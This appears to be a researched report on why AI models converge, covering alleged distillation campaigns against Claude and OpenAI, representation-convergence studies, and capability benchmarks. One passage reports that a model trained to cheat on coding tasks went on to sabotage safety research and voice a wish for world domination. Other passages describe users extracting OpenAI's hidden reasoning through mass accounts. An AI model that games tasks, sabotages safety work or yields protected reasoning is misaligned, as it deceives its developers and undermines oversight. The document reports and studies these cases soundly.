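DeepSeek's small share may still have mattered. Anthropic says that DeepSeek used Claude as a reward model, having it grade answers against a set of criteria. A model trained this way learns to write answers that Claude scores highly, so it might adopt Claude's standards without imitating its writing. DeepSeek also allegedly asked Claude for inoffensive ways to answer questions about dissidents and party leaders. Anthropic thinks the purpose was to teach DeepSeek's models to avoid censored subjects. If so, that part of the training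 was meant to make them behave less like Claude.

Anthropic said it was highly confident about who was responsible. It had matched internet addresses and other technical details of the requests, and in some cases other companies had seen the same actors on their own platforms. It traced the DeepSeek accounts to particular researchers, matched Moonshot's requests to the public profiles of senior staff, and compared the timing of MiniMax's campaign with its public product plans. Nearly half of the MiniMax campaign's traffic moved to a new Claude model within 24 hours of its release.

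Anthropic's account is detailed, but outsiders have only its description of the records. Even the records themselves could show only what somebody asked Claude, not whether the answers went into training or what they changed in the finished model. The alleged volume was large enough to matter. MiniMax's alleged 13 million exchanges are more than five times the number of examples that the Allen Institute used to fine-tune the reasoning version of Olmo 3.

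Anthropic later made an even larger allegation against Alibaba. *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, by the American think tank SCSP, reports the figures as over 28.8 million exchanges through almost 25,000 accounts in about six weeks between April and June 2026. SCSP warns that all of these counts come from Anthropic and that nobody has independently verified them.

### The dispute over Kimi K3

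Moonshot has faced the most public accusations. In July 2026, a week after Kimi K3 came out, the White House adviser Michael Kratsios accused the company of covertly distilling American models, including Anthropic's Fable 5. Randy Xian, a Moonshot employee, suggested that this was implausible because Fable became public on July 1 and K3 on July 15, which would have given Moonshot only 15 days to train a new frontier model. *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) also quotes outside experts who called the accusations "political" and "reckless" and said that nobody holds copyright in a model's output.

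Xian's joke is a good argument against the idea that Moonshot built K3 from the ground up on Fable's outputs, but a weaker one against the idea that Moonshot used them in a late round of fine-tuning, which can be quick. The Allen Institute took only about nine days to do everything after pretraining for its larger Olmo 3 model, although K3 is far bigger.

Huang Zhenxin, who runs Moonshot's enterprise business, gave a fuller denial, saying that K3 was not a distilled copy of existing models and that its gains came from original work on its architecture, according to 李. Moonshot says the new architecture scales about 2.5 times as efficiently as that of K3's predecessor, K2. Even Dean Ball of OpenAI, who attacked the release on other grounds, accepted that distillation could not account for K3's performance. But the denial is more persuasive about K3's abilities than about its manner, because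 a better architecture only helps a model learn more from its training text. Moonshot could have invented the architecture and still trained K3 partly on Claude's answers, in which case K3 might have inherited some of Claude's habits.

On September 30 OpenAI made its own allegation in *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*. It said that a large group of users had manipulated its models into revealing their "protected reasoning", the working a model does before it answers, which OpenAI hides from customers. The activity began in early July. On July 24 and 25 OpenAI saw 16,000 suspicious prompts from 4,000 users, and the number of users had reached 15,000 by July 28, when the company says it stopped the campaign. OpenAI attributed a "core cluster" of the activity to people working for Moonshot but was unsure whether all of the activity was connected. Johnson (2026) points out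 in *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack* that OpenAI published no technical evidence for naming Moonshot and told reporters it was withholding further details for security reasons.

The traffic grew most in late July, after K3 was public. If OpenAI is right about Moonshot, most of the extracted reasoning came too late to shape K3 as released and would matter more for whatever Moonshot trained next. The Stack reports that a paper by eight outside researchers implicated both Kimi and GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese developer Z.ai, in extracting hidden reasoning, which gives the general concern some independent support.

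### Government claims and Chinese documents

The American agencies NSA, CISA and FBI made the broadest accusation in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026). The document names DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI, and describes distillation as the core of their development strategy. It lists the American models that each company allegedly used, but does not give the evidence behind the lists.

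Some entries are hard to accept. According to the advisory, DeepSeek distilled GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, among others, between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. But OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025 and Anthropic released Sonnet 4.5 that September, months after R1 came out. The agencies may have meant later updates of V3, but then their dates are wrong. The list for Moonshot also includes GPT-oss-20b, which OpenAI released under a permissive licence. Distilling such a model would normally count as authorised under the Frontier Model Forum's definition. These problems don't clear the six companies, but they are a reason not to treat the lists as established fact.

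China's commerce ministry called the accusations groundless. *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026), an article in the state-run *Global Times*, reports that a ministry spokesperson described distillation as a common and neutral practice that American companies use too. That defends the method but does not address whether the accused companies used false accounts or broke the terms they had accepted.

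The strongest evidence comes from Chinese researchers' own papers. Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company disclosures, job advertisements and government documents for a November 2026 investigation, published by AsiaOne as *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026). In a November 2024 paper, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University described selecting about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, translating them with another OpenAI model, and training a version of Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B on the resulting 10,750 bilingual examples. Alibaba researchers reported in April 2025 that they had used GPT-4 and GPT-4o to generate training material in languages other than Chinese, which they refined and used to train smaller Qwen models. A February 2026 paper from Shanghai Jiao Tong and the delivery company Meituan describes training a small model on GPT-4o's plans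 for coordinating a team of agents.

These papers show that researchers in China trained models on the outputs of American models and considered this ordinary enough to publish, but not that the companies' best commercial models depend on the practice. An American official told Reuters that industrial-scale distillation was the main reason Chinese models had narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with the Chinese developers disagreed and said it was one of several factors, along with better engineering, algorithms and data.

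Benchmark scores cannot show whether distillation has narrowed the gap between American and Chinese models. SCSP reproduces an index from the research group Epoch AI that combines results from more than 50 benchmarks. In its chart, the best American model's lead over the best Chinese one fell from about 26 points in September 2023 to about 3 in January 2025, then rose to about 9 in November 2025. The lead grew in 2025 while, according to the agencies, distillation continued on a huge scale, but it might have grown more without distillation.

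### Copying in other directions

Most of these cases concern Chinese models allegedly trained on the outputs of American ones. Even if every allegation is true, the cases do not explain why the models of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google resemble one another.

There is certainly some distillation of Chinese models in the United States. In July 2026 the Chinese commerce ministry said that "many American artificial intelligence enterprises" had distilled Chinese models, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Beijing Accuses US AI Firms of Training Models on Chinese Examples* (2026). One documented case is the Allen Institute, which trained Olmo 3 on answers from Alibaba's and DeepSeek's models. But the institute is a non-profit that used openly released models and described what it did, so its example is poor evidence about the largest American companies.

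The clearest evidence about those companies concerns xAI. Semafor's *Elon Musk admits xAI distilled OpenAI models* (2026) reports that Musk, under cross-examination in his lawsuit against OpenAI in April 2026, admitted that xAI had distilled OpenAI's models to some extent. TechRound, citing *The New York Times* and Reuters, adds that he said "partly" and told the court, "Generally A.I. companies distill other A.I. companies." An admission in court by a company's own chief executive is more convincing than an accusation from a competitor. Still, "partly" could mean anything from a few thousand test answers to a large share of Grok's fine-tuning data, and Musk had an interest in presenting the practice as normal.

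The evidence about OpenAI, Anthropic and Google is thinner and mostly concerns comparing models with competitors' rather than training on them. *TechCrunch* reported in December 2024 that contractors working on Google's Gemini were rating its answers against Claude's. Google said it compared models but denied training Gemini on Anthropic's. In August 2025 *Wired* reported that Anthropic had cut off OpenAI's access to Claude for breaking its terms. OpenAI had been testing Claude against its own models on coding, writing and safety, and said such testing was standard in the industry.

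Comparing models can also spread traits, though less directly than distillation does. If a team's model keeps losing to Claude on coding questions, the team will study what Claude does and try to match it. The team may copy the strengths it notices, but it is less likely to pick up the small verbal habits that distillation transfers by accident.

### Imitation under uncertainty

Developers also imitate features of rival products without using those products' outputs. In a 1983 article, *The Iron Cage Revisited*, the sociologists Paul DiMaggio and Walter Powell argued that organisations in the same field often grow more alike without necessarily growing more efficient, so a practice's being common doesn't prove that it works. They attributed the growing similarity to three pressures.

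Coercive pressure comes from governments and other organisations that a firm depends on. Since 2023, Chinese regulations have required public AI services to uphold "core socialist values", which gives every Chinese developer a reason to make its models avoid the same political questions. OpenAI and Anthropic do not sell their models in China and have no such reason, so this pressure should make Chinese models more like one another and less like American ones.

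Under mimetic pressure, managers who do not know what will work copy an organisation that seems successful. In December 2024 Google launched Deep Research, a tool that reads many web pages and writes a report. OpenAI launched its own "deep research" in February 2025, and later that month Perplexity, an AI search company, used the name too. The task may explain why the three tools work in similar ways, but it does little to explain why they share a name.

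Normative pressure comes from professions, whose members learn the same methods and move between employers. Amodei and Brown had worked on training with human preferences before they helped found Anthropic, and unsurprisingly Anthropic built its early assistants that way too. They already thought the method was a sensible way to make a model helpful, so they did not need to copy a competitor's product.

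Alchian also expected firms to imitate apparently successful competitors, but he thought the market would then select among the results. DiMaggio and Powell give more reason to doubt that it will. If every developer adopts the same practice at once, customers have no alternative to choose, and a mediocre practice can last for years.

### What this view predicts

Copying and market selection often predict the same similarities. Anthropic says the three Chinese companies targeted the skills that most distinguish Claude, and customers pay for those skills. If MiniMax's next model writes code more like Claude, either copying or market selection could explain it.

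Shared quirks that serve no purpose are better evidence of common inputs or copying than shared useful traits. Competition for buyers is unlikely to lead two developers' models to the same odd metaphor, wrong date or habit of mentioning goblins, unless the quirk is a side effect of something buyers like. Shared text and distillation can easily produce such matches, and other explanations become less plausible as the quirk becomes more arbitrary.

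Similarity should also depend on what each developer had access to. If MiniMax trained on Claude, its models should resemble Claude more than Gemini, especially in coding and tool use, where it allegedly sent its prompts. Its next model should also resemble the Claude release it switched its traffic to more than older ones. If a company loses access to a model, its own later models should start to become less similar to that model. Every developer can read chatbot text on the web, so that text should make all later models more like the most widely used chatbots, without making any particular pair of developers' models especially similar. A shared contractor should make its customers' models alike in the areas it worked on, and the effect should fade for any customer that leaves.

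Developers could test for distillation more directly. The NSA, CISA and FBI advise American companies to subtly alter the answers they give suspected distillers to make those answers less valuable. A company could instead plant a harmless oddity in the answers, as mapmakers used to add fake streets to catch anyone who copied their maps. If the oddity appeared in the suspect's next model and nowhere else, it would be far better evidence than a count of exchanges. If developers who never had access to Claude produced models just as similar to it, distillation could not be the main reason for the resemblance.

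## The view that the data and the task leave few good answers

Any competent model asked for 347 × 28 will answer 9,716. The problem has one right answer and every developer trains for accuracy, which is enough to explain the agreement without copying or competition. Some researchers think a similar explanation accounts for much more of what models have in common. On their view, models that learn to predict human writing well will end up alike even if their developers never look at one another's work.

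Both the task and the training data can limit a model's answers. A multiplication problem has only one correct answer. "Name a tree" has hundreds, but English writers are far more likely to treat the oak as a typical tree than the hornbeam, and a model can learn that preference. Two developers' models can learn the same preference without training on any of the same documents. If OpenAI trained on one half of the web and Google on the other, an error on a single page would reach only one of them, but both halves would include writers who compare time to a river.

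If this view is right, strong models should be more alike than weak ones. Base models should already favour the answers that finished assistants give, and developers should find it hard to teach a model an answer that human writers would not give.

### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

Huh, Cheung and colleagues at MIT set out the most general version of the view in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2024). They propose that neural networks trained on different data and for different purposes are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. The name refers to Plato's allegory of prisoners in a cave who see only the shadows of things. In this comparison, a photograph of a dog and a sentence about it are two shadows of the same animal, and a network that learns enough from either kind of shadow should arrive at a similar model of the world.

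The hypothesis is about representations, the lists of numbers that a network turns its inputs into. Inputs that the network treats as similar get similar lists. Researchers can't compare two networks' numbers directly, because the lists may differ in length and the same position may stand for different things, so they compare which inputs each network puts close together. Huh and colleagues took captioned pictures from Wikipedia, gave the pictures to vision models and the captions to language models, and found each item's ten nearest neighbours in each model. If a photo of the Eiffel Tower and its caption share three of their ten neighbours, that item scores 0.3. The overall score is the average across all items.

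Language models that predicted text better were also more similar to vision models. In a separate comparison of 78 vision models, those that solved more kinds of task resembled one another more.

Huh and colleagues give several reasons to expect models to converge. Every additional task rules out some representations, because one good enough for recognising animals may be useless for judging distance. Larger networks can represent more solutions, so they are more likely to find the single best one, if it exists. Networks also tend to learn simple solutions even when complicated ones fit the data equally well. These arguments apply only to general-purpose models, since a system built only to predict protein structures could rely on shortcuts that are useless elsewhere. The argument from size also assumes that a single best solution exists, which is much of what a critic would dispute.

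They also derive the result mathematically for a simplified world. The derivation concerns networks that learn to tell whether two observations occurred close together in time. With enough data, the similarity that such a network assigns to observations a and b equals, up to a constant, their pointwise mutual information:

PMI(a, b) = log [ P(a and b together) / (P(a) × P(b)) ]

If thunder and lightning occur together eight times as often as they would by chance, their pointwise mutual information (PMI) is log 8. If every event had exactly one picture and one description, pictures would occur together at the same rates as descriptions, so a network trained only on pictures and one trained only on descriptions would learn the same similarities. The real world does not meet this condition. Huh and colleagues concede that a picture can hardly convey "I believe in the freedom of speech", and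 that models with access to fundamentally different information cannot arrive at the same representation.

The measured agreement was also modest, reaching only 0.16 out of a possible 1. Two unrelated models would score about 0.01 on a set of this size, so 0.16 is well above chance, but the models still disagreed about more than eight neighbours in ten.

### Later tests of the hypothesis

Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, found two sources of false similarity between networks. On some common measures, networks that represent each input with a longer list of numbers score higher even when they are unrelated. Researchers also often compare every pair of layers and report the best match, which gives deeper networks more chances of a lucky one. To correct for both, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the data so that captions no longer went with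 their pictures, recalculated the scores many times, and counted only similarity beyond what the shuffled data produced.

Most of the trend then disappeared from measures that compare the whole arrangement of items. Models still matched on which items were neighbours, but not on how far apart the items were. Gröger and colleagues call this narrower claim the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis, after Plato's student.

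Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Back into Plato's Cave* that even the agreement about neighbours is limited to broad categories, and that vision and language models arrange the details differently. In a set of 1,024 pictures, the nearest neighbour of a car may be whatever other vehicle the set contains. They enlarged the set to 15 million, which allowed a vision model to find a car in the same pose and a language model to find a caption about the same type of car. The share of neighbours that the two models had in common fell from 0.135 to 0.008. They also found that, among newer language models, those with higher scores on reasoning and knowledge benchmarks no longer matched vision models more closely.

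Language models agreed with one another much more than with vision models. When Koepke and colleagues gave six language models captions of pictures from the same category, the models ranked the similarities in nearly the same order, with correlations of 0.94 to 0.98 across model families. This is the more relevant comparison for rival chatbots, and it supports the hypothesis, but it doesn't show whether the world forces language models to organise text in similar ways or whether they do so because they share training text. Comparing pictures with captions was a better test because vision and language models learn from different material, and there the agreement was coarse.

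The theory is also unsettled. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) notes that researchers have not agreed on what the models would be converging towards. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) points out that the measures which survived the correction by Gröger and colleagues compare different things from those that failed, so the contrast is hard to interpret. In *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026), Shi, Han and colleagues argue that the training procedure and objective determine which criteria of similarity separately trained models reliably meet. If so, developers' choices affect how their models are similar.

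Similar representations also don't guarantee similar answers. Two botanists can agree completely about how trees are related and still name different trees when asked for an example.

### Where favourite metaphors come from

Fortier and colleagues ran 100 open-ended prompts 50 times each on four models from the Olmo 3 and Tülu 3 projects, after every stage of post-training. They measured how similar in meaning each model's answers to the same prompt were, with higher scores for more similar answers. The averages were already between 0.71 and 0.81 after supervised fine-tuning, and were between 0.81 and 0.84 by the end of training. Nearly the same prompts produced the most uniform answers from one stage to the next.

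These figures measure how much a model repeats itself, not how much it resembles a competitor's model. But different models often repeated the same thing. In the sample answers that Fortier and colleagues published, all four models compared time to a river after every stage.

Fine-tuning might have taught the models this, or it might have brought out a tendency they already had. To find out, Fortier and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B, a base model from Meta, on 950 general examples that included no requests for metaphors. They added 30 metaphors on other subjects to teach the format, then asked for 100 metaphors about each of five subjects. For four of the subjects, one image was clearly the most common: a river for time, a photograph for nostalgia, a shadow for doubt and a map for language. None of these images had appeared in the fine-tuning data. The model's answers about hope were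 more varied.

The researchers then added a single metaphor for each subject and trained the model again. When the metaphor used the model's most common image for that subject, the image appeared in 48% to 92% of answers, but when it used the sixth most common, the image appeared in only 1% to 12%. They also tried food images that the model had never produced, comparing time to a sandwich and nostalgia to a cupcake from a bakery that had closed. Although training repeated each example about 14 times and the test prompt had the same wording as the example, the model never used any of the food images. It still compared time to a river in 48% of its answers.

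Fortier and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning can amplify a preference but not introduce one, though their own follow-up suggests this is too strong. When they repeated an implausible metaphor about time five to seven times in the training set, the model learned it, although the copies made up less than 1% of the examples. The researchers reply that even one matching example is a strong intervention, because models have preferred answers to many prompts that never occur in their fine-tuning data. That is a good reason to think the preferences come from pretraining, but it does not make them inevitable. A developer who disliked the comparison of time to a river could probably remove it with very little effort, so if rival models all keep using it, that is partly because developers have not tried to remove it.

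Fortier and colleagues also tested base models from three developers: Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, the Allen Institute's Olmo 3 7B and Alibaba's Qwen3 8B. When asked to complete a sentence about time, the models gave images ranging from a rubber band to a worm. Their answers became much more uniform when the researchers put a chatbot-style opening, "Sure! Happy to help.", in front. All three models then most often gave a shadow for doubt and a bridge for language. For time, Llama gave a river in 87% of its answers, while Olmo and Qwen most often gave a thief. The most common image for nostalgia differed between all three models, as did the one for hope, though the images for hope were similar (a light, a candle and a lighthouse).

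These base models shared some favourites before any post-training, but not all. Llama's favourite image for language changed from a bridge in the base model to a map after the researchers fine-tuned it. Rivers appeared in 82% of the answers about time when the researchers put clichéd metaphors in the prompt as examples, and in 27% when the examples were less conventional. Pretraining seems to leave a model with several likely answers, and later training or the wording of a prompt can determine which one it favours.

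### One-word answers, stage by stage

The metaphor experiments cover five subjects. *The One-Word Census* (Parikh, 2026) used 96 prompts such as "Name a tree", each with an instruction to reply in one word, and collected answers from 105 models as a standard of comparison. It scores each answer by its surprisal, which is roughly −log₂ of its share of the other models' answers. An answer that makes up half of them scores 1 bit, and one that makes up a quarter scores 2 bits. A model with a low average tends to give the same answers as other models.

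Parikh then gave the same prompts to open models at successive stages of training. The table gives each model's average surprisal, followed by the share of its answers that matched the most common answer among the 105 models.

| Stage | Olmo 3.1 32B | Olmo 3 7B | Tülu 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 5.88 bits, 23% | 5.82 bits, 25% | 8.69 bits, 5% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 2.44 bits, 54% | 3.74 bits, 37% | 5.62 bits, 22% |
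| Preference optimisation | 2.18 bits, 58% | 3.36 bits, 43% | 5.75 bits, 19% |
| Reinforcement learning | 2.15 bits, 57% | 3.26 bits, 42% | 5.92 bits, 18% |

Supervised fine-tuning moved every model much closer to the others, and the later stages changed little. But base models continue a text rather than reply to a request, so part of this shift came from learning to answer. Parikh therefore also took about six popular answers in each category and checked which one each model gave the highest probability. The base models ranked the most common answer first in 56% to 68% of categories, compared with 17% by chance. For Olmo 3.1 32B, supervised fine-tuning left this figure at 68% but strengthened the preference, raising the most common answer's share of the probability among these candidates from 44% to 58%.

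This supports Fortier and colleagues' account, in which pretraining supplies the preference and fine-tuning strengthens it. But a model that simply matched human writing should also reproduce its variety. About 31% of people in an American survey named an oak first when asked for a tree, whereas oak made up 95% of the models' answers. Human preferences may explain why oak is the most common answer, but not why models rarely name any other tree.

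Models also don't simply choose the most common words. Parikh found that the winning answer was the most common English word among the answers given in only 14 of the 96 categories. "Potato" is more common in English than "carrot", the winning vegetable, but it made up only 4 of 828 answers to "Name a vegetable". If models had chosen among the same answers in proportion to word frequency, the winner would have taken 12% of answers on average instead of 63%. Frequency did have some effect, since more common words tended to get more answers. This result rules out only the simplest version of the view, because a typical vegetable need not be the one people write about most. Nobody has identified which feature of the training text makes "carrot" the winner.

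One popular answer apparently came from fine-tuning. When Parikh asked 105 models for any word, "serendipity" made up 46% of their answers. The base version of Olmo 3.1 32B never gave it in 199 attempts. After supervised fine-tuning it was the model's most common answer, at 14%, before it fell to 7% and then 2% in later stages. Parikh found the word in 395 of about 2.15 million fine-tuning examples. Some of these included a simulated tool, written by a language model, that returned random words, and "serendipity" was the word it returned most often. This is only a correlation, but it suggests that the answer may have come from another model rather than from human writers.

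Even the base models' preferences may not come only from human writing. Developers trained all the base models in these studies after ChatGPT came out, so the training text may have included chatbot answers. A base model trained only on text from before ChatGPT would be a better test. If it also preferred rivers, oaks and carrots, chatbots could not be the source of those preferences.

### What later training changes

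A model's style depends much more on post-training. Qiu and colleagues found that Olmo 3 and Tülu 3 acquired different ways of opening and closing an answer during supervised fine-tuning. By the end of training, the two models differed more than they had after that stage in whether they used headers, but less in how heavily they used lists. The difference in the variety of their vocabulary grew during preference optimisation and then shrank. A question does not require a model to begin with "Certainly!" or end with an offer of further help, so it is unsurprising that two projects can make different choices.

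Preference optimisation brought the two models closer in wording as well as in overall meaning. In Parikh's test, however, the same stage moved Tülu slightly away from the other 105 models. The studies used different prompts, so the results may not conflict. But two models from one institute can evidently become more like each other without both becoming more like other developers' models.

DeepSeek's models are better evidence that one base can lead to very different assistants. V3-0324 and V3.2 both descend from the V3 base model, and V3.2 had no separate pretraining run. Yet V3-0324 averaged 1.61 bits in Parikh's census and V3.2 averaged 3.23, so V3.2's answers were typically about a third as likely among the other models' answers as V3-0324's were. V3-0324 gave the same answer all eight times in 35 of the 96 categories, while V3.2 did so in 7. Their most common answers differed in 40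 categories.

Part of the gap comes from how widely the models sample. When Parikh used a setting that favours each model's most likely answer, the scores were closer, at 1.48 and 2.03 bits. DeepSeek also continued training V3.2 before it applied a new reinforcement learning method, so post-training alone may not account for the difference. But the original pretraining did not determine how conventional the finished model would be.

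### The assistant as a character

Marks and colleagues have a broader explanation for why assistants seem alike. They argue that a base model speaks in the voices of characters from its training text, from real people to fictional robots. Given a document laid out as a conversation between a user and an assistant, the model can continue the assistant's part much as it would a character's lines in a play. This may be why "Sure! Happy to help." had such a strong effect on the base models that Fortier and colleagues tested. Post-training then makes the assistant more knowledgeable and helpful, but on this account it refines a character from the pretraining text rather than creating a new kind.

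The main evidence is that training a model to have one trait can also give it others. When Anthropic trained Claude to cheat on coding tasks, the model also sabotaged safety research and expressed a desire for world domination. Marks and colleagues explain that the cheating was evidence about the assistant's character, since a person who cheats may well be malicious in other ways. When the researchers explicitly asked for the cheating during training, Claude no longer expressed that desire, presumably because following an instruction does not imply malice. If ordinary traits are linked in the same way, developers who each train only for helpfulness could end up with models that are similarly polite and warm.

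Anthropic says that human-like behaviour is the default for AI assistants, and that it would not know how to train one without it. That would explain why rival chatbots broadly resemble each other, but human writing contains curt experts and anxious flatterers as well as patient teachers, and developers still choose which of these characters to encourage. Marks and colleagues are also unsure how complete their account of the model as a character is, because post-training might give a model goals that do not belong to the character. The account may become less accurate as the amount of post-training grows, and that amount grew substantially in 2025.

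### What the view leaves to developers

The data and the task best explain why models share correct answers, similar ways of organising text, and stock choices that base models already favour. Customers could not have created a preference that existed before post-training, but they could have kept it in place by not complaining, since developers can change such preferences and complaints would have given them a reason to. The data and the task also explain shared mistakes that are common in human writing, although whether more accurate models share more errors is a separate question.

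This view does much less to explain how completely one answer dominates the others, how an assistant opens and formats its replies, or which human character it most resembles. The DeepSeek models, and the differences between Olmo 3 and Tülu 3, show that developers can produce models that differ in these traits even when the models share a base or come from the same institute. If competitors' models nonetheless have the same manner, pretraining is unlikely to be the whole reason. The developers may have copied one another, bought from the same suppliers or responded to the same customers. Another possibility, which Huh and colleagues suggest, is that researchers have similar tastes and often try to build systems that think like people.

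## Whether capabilities and agent features have converged

After OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, no competitor matched it for almost a year on the most comprehensive index of AI capability. In 2026 the lead on the same index changed hands within weeks. Rival models therefore look much closer in ability than before, but how much closer depends on whether the gap is measured in points, months or completed jobs.

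### Putting many benchmarks on one scale

A single benchmark is useful for comparing models for only a few years at most. Two early models would both score zero on research mathematics even if one were far better than the other, and two recent ones would both get nearly full marks on an old test of common sense. Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* therefore combines many tests. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) explains the method, which resembles the way examiners compare students who took different exams. If enough models take both an easy test and a hard one, their scores show how much harder the second test is. Researchers can then compare a model that took only the easy test with one that took only the hard one. Ho and colleagues used this method to put 179 models and 38 benchmarks on one scale.

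The index gives each model a capability, C, and each benchmark a difficulty, D, and a slope, α:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

A model scores 50% when its capability equals the benchmark's difficulty, and the slope determines how quickly scores rise around that point. The scale is arbitrary, so Epoch AI sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) at 130 and GPT-5 (August 2025) at 150.

Epoch AI's *Methodology* compares two benchmarks that both have a difficulty of 145.4. On ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles with a slope of 0.21, a model with a capability score of 145 should score 48% and a model at 150 should score 72%. On WeirdML, with a slope of 0.08, the same two models should score 49% and 59%. So the same difference in capability can produce a gap of 24 percentage points on one test and 10 on another.

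### The gaps since 2023

The table shows the highest score each developer's models had reached by each date, according to data Epoch AI collected up to the beginning of September 2026. The last column is for open-weight models. The other three developers' best models are closed.

| By the end of | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google | Best open-weight model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 126.2 | 121.1 | 116.9 | 118.0 (Mixtral 8x7B) |
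| 2024 | 142.7 | 134.3 | 135.2 | 133.1 (DeepSeek-V3) |
| 2025 | 155.1 | 150.0 | 153.1 | 146.5 (DeepSeek-V3.2) |
| August 2026 | 161.7 | 162.5 | 157.1 | 157.3 (Kimi K3) |

Among the three American companies, the leader's margin over the runner-up rose from 5.1 points to 7.5 in 2024, when OpenAI released its o1 reasoning model, and then fell to 0.8. The margin over the third company fell from 9.3 points to 5.4. The index's scores are too uncertain to show that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, the leader in August 2026, was better than OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro. The 90% interval for Claude Fable 5 runs from 159.3 to 165.8.

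Later releases kept the leaders close but did not settle their order. Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, gives OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra 166 on the index and Anthropic's Fable 5.1 164. A competing index put the same two models the other way round, with Fable 5.1 five points ahead, according to Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking GPT-6 Astra* (2026). By mid-November Anthropic had released Fable 5.2 and OpenAI had released GPT-6.2 Astra. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) ranks Fable 5.2 first and GPT-6.2 Astra second, at about 62, with Google's Gemini 4 Carbon close behind at 60. (The two indices use different scales, so their points are not comparable.)

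The gap between developers seems to have narrowed more in months than in points. GPT-4 led the Epoch index for eleven and a half months before Claude 3 Opus narrowly passed it in February 2024. GPT-5.5 Pro, released in April 2026, led for less than seven weeks. This is partly because the whole field is now improving faster. Epoch AI calculates that the best score rose by about 6 points a year among models without long reasoning and by about 14 a year among those with it. A developer five points behind would need about ten months to reach the leader's present score at 6 points a year, but only about four months at 14.

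Open-weight models have also caught up faster, but less steadily. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B was the first open-weight model to match GPT-4's score, 16 months after GPT-4. Open-weight models took about seven months to match o1 and eight to match GPT-5. Moonshot's Kimi K3 passed the standard version of GPT-5.4 after little more than four months. Landmark models like these take longer than average to match. Epoch AI measured an average lag of three months, or about 7 points, in October 2025, and its figures for the first months of 2026 show a lag of four months, or 8 points.

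The gap in points between open and closed models shows no steady trend. It was 8.2 points at the end of 2023, about 3 in January 2025, when DeepSeek released R1, and 8.6 at the end of 2025. The August 2026 gap of 5.2 points also makes open models look closer than usual, because Kimi K3 was new and GPT-6 Astra had not yet come out.

Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, think the gap moves in cycles. A closed developer makes an advance and pulls ahead, then others work out how to reproduce it, sometimes with help from distillation. They divide the history of language models into three eras (early scaling, reasoning and agents) and find that open models caught up in half the time in each era as in the one before. Three eras are limited evidence of a trend, and they chose the benchmarks for each era partly by "personal taste and popularity". But the cycle fits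 the table, in which o1 widened the gaps in 2024 and competitors then narrowed them.

At any given date, how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones differs from skill to skill. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports a lag of six to seven months in cybersecurity and about seven months in reasoning about how to assemble IKEA furniture, compared with four months on the general index. Epoch AI also warns that open-weight developers may tune their models more aggressively to benchmarks, which would make the general gap look smaller than it is. Lambert (2026), in *Reading today's open-closed performance gap*, objects to treating the gap as a single distance because that hides which capabilities the open models have and which they lack.

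### A large gap on freelance work

The Remote Labor Index gives AI agents real freelance projects in fields such as architecture, animation, audio and data analysis, and measures how often evaluators judge the result at least as good as a human professional's. When the index came out in October 2025, the best agent scored 2.5%. By July 2026, GPT-5.5 had reached 6.3% and Fable 5 16.1%, according to the newsletter Import AI (2026). A table in Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* lists November scores of 41.3% for Fable 5.2 and 20.8% for GPT-6 Astra, but none for Gemini or the newer GPT-6.2 Astra.

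On these numbers, Anthropic's lead over OpenAI doubled in four months, from about 10 percentage points to about 20, while the general indices had the two companies within a few points of each other. The wider lead may not mean that the models diverged in ability. In the formula behind the Epoch index, a fixed difference in capability multiplies the odds of success by a fixed amount. Fable 5's odds in July (16.1 successes to 83.9 failures) were about 2.9 times GPT-5.5's, and Fable 5.2's odds in November were about 2.7 times GPT-6 Astra's. If the formula suits this benchmark, the difference in ability hardly changed, and the lead in percentage points grew because both companies' models had moved up from the bottom of the scale, where differences in ability have little effect on scores.

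The November gap between Anthropic and OpenAI also comes almost entirely from one model, Fable 5.2. Anthropic's Opus 5.5 scored 21.3%, almost the same as GPT-6 Astra, and its Fable 5.1 scored 17.9%. The difference between two of Anthropic's models is as large as the gap between the companies, so what each company has access to can't fully explain that gap.

### Apparent ties

GPT-6.2 Astra and Fable 5.2 scored nearly the same, 79 and 75, on AA-Robotics, which tests how well language models understand and plan actions in the physical world. Artificial Analysis is adding harder tasks because OpenAI's and Anthropic's models can already do most of the basic ones.

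The gap between the companies' models was much larger on another robotics test, RoboDojo Sim, where Fable 5.2 scored 64.9% and GPT-6 Astra scored 29.8%. Anthropic ran this test itself and used an older OpenAI model. Fable's score had risen from 27.6% in a single release, so the newer GPT-6.2 Astra may have made a similar jump. Still, the near-tie on AA-Robotics is not enough to conclude that the two companies' models are equally good at robotics.

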